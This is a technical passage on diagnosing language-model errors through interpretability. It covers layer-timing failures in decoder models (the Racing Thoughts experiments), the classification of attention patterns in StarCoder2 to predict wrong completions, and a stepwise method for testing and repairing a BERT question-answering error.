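The sign errors ended in late layers, but some question-answering errors seem to depend on what happens in the first half of a model. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave decoder models short texts such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." They asked either "Is it a geographical feature?" or "Is it a financial institution?" A model had to answer both versions correctly to get credit, so guessing would score 25%. Other texts gave a country's capital a new name or revealed the gender of someone in a given profession.

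Gemma-2-9B did very well on the plain texts, but adding unrelated sentences from Wikipedia sharply reduced its accuracy. With three extra sentences around the cue, it correctly answered only 50% of the question pairs about ambiguous words.

Lepori and colleagues explain this as a race between two processes. One uses "fishing rod" to settle the meaning of "bank", and the other moves information about "bank" to the question tokens. Suppose the second process happens in layer 10, but the vector for "bank" doesn't represent a riverbank until layer 14. The question tokens then receive the unsettled meaning. The model runs each layer only once, so it can't send the vector from layer 14 back to layer 10.

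"Bank" correctly draws on "fishing rod", and the question correctly draws on "bank", so the error lies in the timing across layers. An attention diagram would show no wrong dependency, and removing the head that attends to "bank" would discard information needed to answer the question.

To find out which layers the model uses to read the context, the researchers blocked attention to the cue sentence five layers at a time. This reduced accuracy only when the blocked layers were in about the first half of the model. Blocking attention to the unrelated sentences improved accuracy, again only in the first half. At around layer 20, near the model's midpoint, scores calculated from the final token's vector began to differ between questions the model would get right and those it would get wrong.

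They then examined when a word's meaning settled by copying its vector into a new prompt and having the model describe it. In one text where "bow" meant a ribbon, the vector from layer 6 still produced a description of a bow and arrow, while the one from layer 8 produced a description of a decorative knot. Unrelated sentences in the text made the right meaning appear at a later layer. For some wrong answers, though, the right meaning appeared in none of the layers they checked, so those errors may not be caused by the meaning settling too late.

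In the most direct test, the researchers copied the word's vector from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same run. If the meaning had arrived too late, this should make it available earlier. Accuracy on ambiguous words rose by more than 30 points. It rose by a similar amount when the researchers kept the copied vector fixed through the layers in between, so extra processing wasn't the reason. Results were similar with Llama 2.

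However, the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted it as corrected if any pair worked. No single pair produced the 30-point gain, and copying late vectors into the earliest layers often made performance worse. Adding random noise to the vectors helped only slightly, but the noise was just 1% or 5% of a vector's size, which may be too small for a fair comparison. Copying in the late vector of an unrelated word would be a better control. The attention-blocking results are stronger evidence that timing matters, because they don't depend on choosing layers separately for each question.

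Timing may matter less in BERT, which scores the passage tokens themselves, so a late improvement to the vector for "Anna" still counts. But an answer that takes two steps could still fail because of timing. Suppose the passage is "Anna is a watchmaker. The watchmaker repaired the clock." One head connects "watchmaker" to "repaired" in layer 6, but the head that passes information from "watchmaker" to "Anna" acts in layer 5. The vector for "Anna" would then lack the information about the repair, even though each head attended to the right word. Van Aken and colleagues saw low-confidence errors in BERT where words stayed in their early topical groups almost to the final layer, and some of these errors might have a similar cause.

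### Predicting an error without explaining it

A debugger might try to skip these experiments by training a program to recognise the attention patterns that accompany errors. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tried this with three sizes of StarCoder2, a decoder model for computer code. The models had to fill in missing pieces of Java programs, such as a number, an operator or the end of a line.

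The researchers treated each head's attention weights as an image. They trained a vision model to summarise these images, then sorted each head's patterns into groups of similar ones. A classifier used the group for every head to predict whether the completion was right. The smallest model had 720 heads and the largest had 1,920. Half of the completions were right, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier's accuracy ranged from about 55% to just over 70%, depending on the task. It did best on line endings, and different heads were informative for different tasks.

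Even a classifier that was right 70% of the time on both right and wrong answers would raise many false alarms. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, it would flag 134 of BERT-base's errors, which number about 192, along with 242 right answers. Its accuracy also wouldn't show that the patterns caused the errors. Unusual code could produce an unusual pattern and also be harder to complete, and then switching off the head might change nothing.

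Katzy and colleagues tested some of the informative heads by switching them off for 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong line completions. In the largest model, switching off a small number of heads gave a net gain of up to 271 right completions. But there were gains from switching off heads whose patterns indicated right completions as well as heads whose patterns indicated wrong ones, so the classifier evidently found heads worth investigating without identifying which were harmful. When the researchers switched off a few hundred of these heads, every right completion became wrong and no wrong one became right. The gain of 271 also comes from a test with equal numbers of right and wrong completions. A model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose, so the same change could produce a net loss.

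### Testing an error in BERT

If BERT answers "Peter" to "Who repaired the clock?" when the correct answer is "Anna", an easy first test is to remove unrelated sentences one at a time, or to swap "repaired" and "broken". If removing an unrelated sentence changes the answer to "Anna", the problem may be distraction or timing. If BERT still answers "Peter" after the swap, which makes "Peter" correct, it may be relying on a shortcut.

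Testing whole layers next makes sense because BERT-base has only 12. Replacing the outputs of every combination of the 12 MLPs with their averages takes 4,095 runs for one question. The researcher can also block attention in a few layers at a time and copy the vector for "Anna" from a later layer into earlier ones. If the copying corrects the answer, the information was in the model but arrived too late for some other component to use.

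These tests leave fewer heads to examine. The researcher should switch those heads off in groups, because of self-repair, and at every token, because a head may affect "Peter" by first changing "repaired".

Finding a direction to change is harder in BERT than in the sign study because BERT scores both names with the same start vector S, whereas plus and minus have different scoring vectors. Suppose an MLP adds 1.0 to the start score of "Anna" and 1.2 to that of "Peter". Removing the part of its output along S at every token would change the gap by only 0.2, ignoring the effects on later layers. Removing it only at "Peter" would change the gap by 1.2, but that requires knowing that "Peter" is wrong. A more useful direction would separate right candidates from wrong ones in a set of training passages. The researcher would then have to check that it still does so in new passages.

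A repair also has to correct more answers than it spoils. If a model has accuracy a, and the repair corrects a share f of its errors and breaks a share b of its right answers, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a)f − ab.

BERT-base has an accuracy of 0.808 on SQuAD, so a repair that corrected 35% of its errors would raise accuracy only if it made fewer than about 8.3% of the right answers wrong.

The correct answers used to test a repair need to include those most like the errors. In the sign study, these were the correct minus signs, and testing only plus signs would have made Llama's repair look harmless. For the "Peter" error, they would be questions where the correct answer is the second person in the passage, because a repair that only favours the first person would fail on them. The test should also include questions that BERT got right by a small margin.

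Before testing a repair on new passages, a researcher should choose its strength and a rule for when to apply it. The rule can't depend on knowing the right answer. It also helps to compare the repair with a random change of the same size and to check the complete answer, not only the start score.
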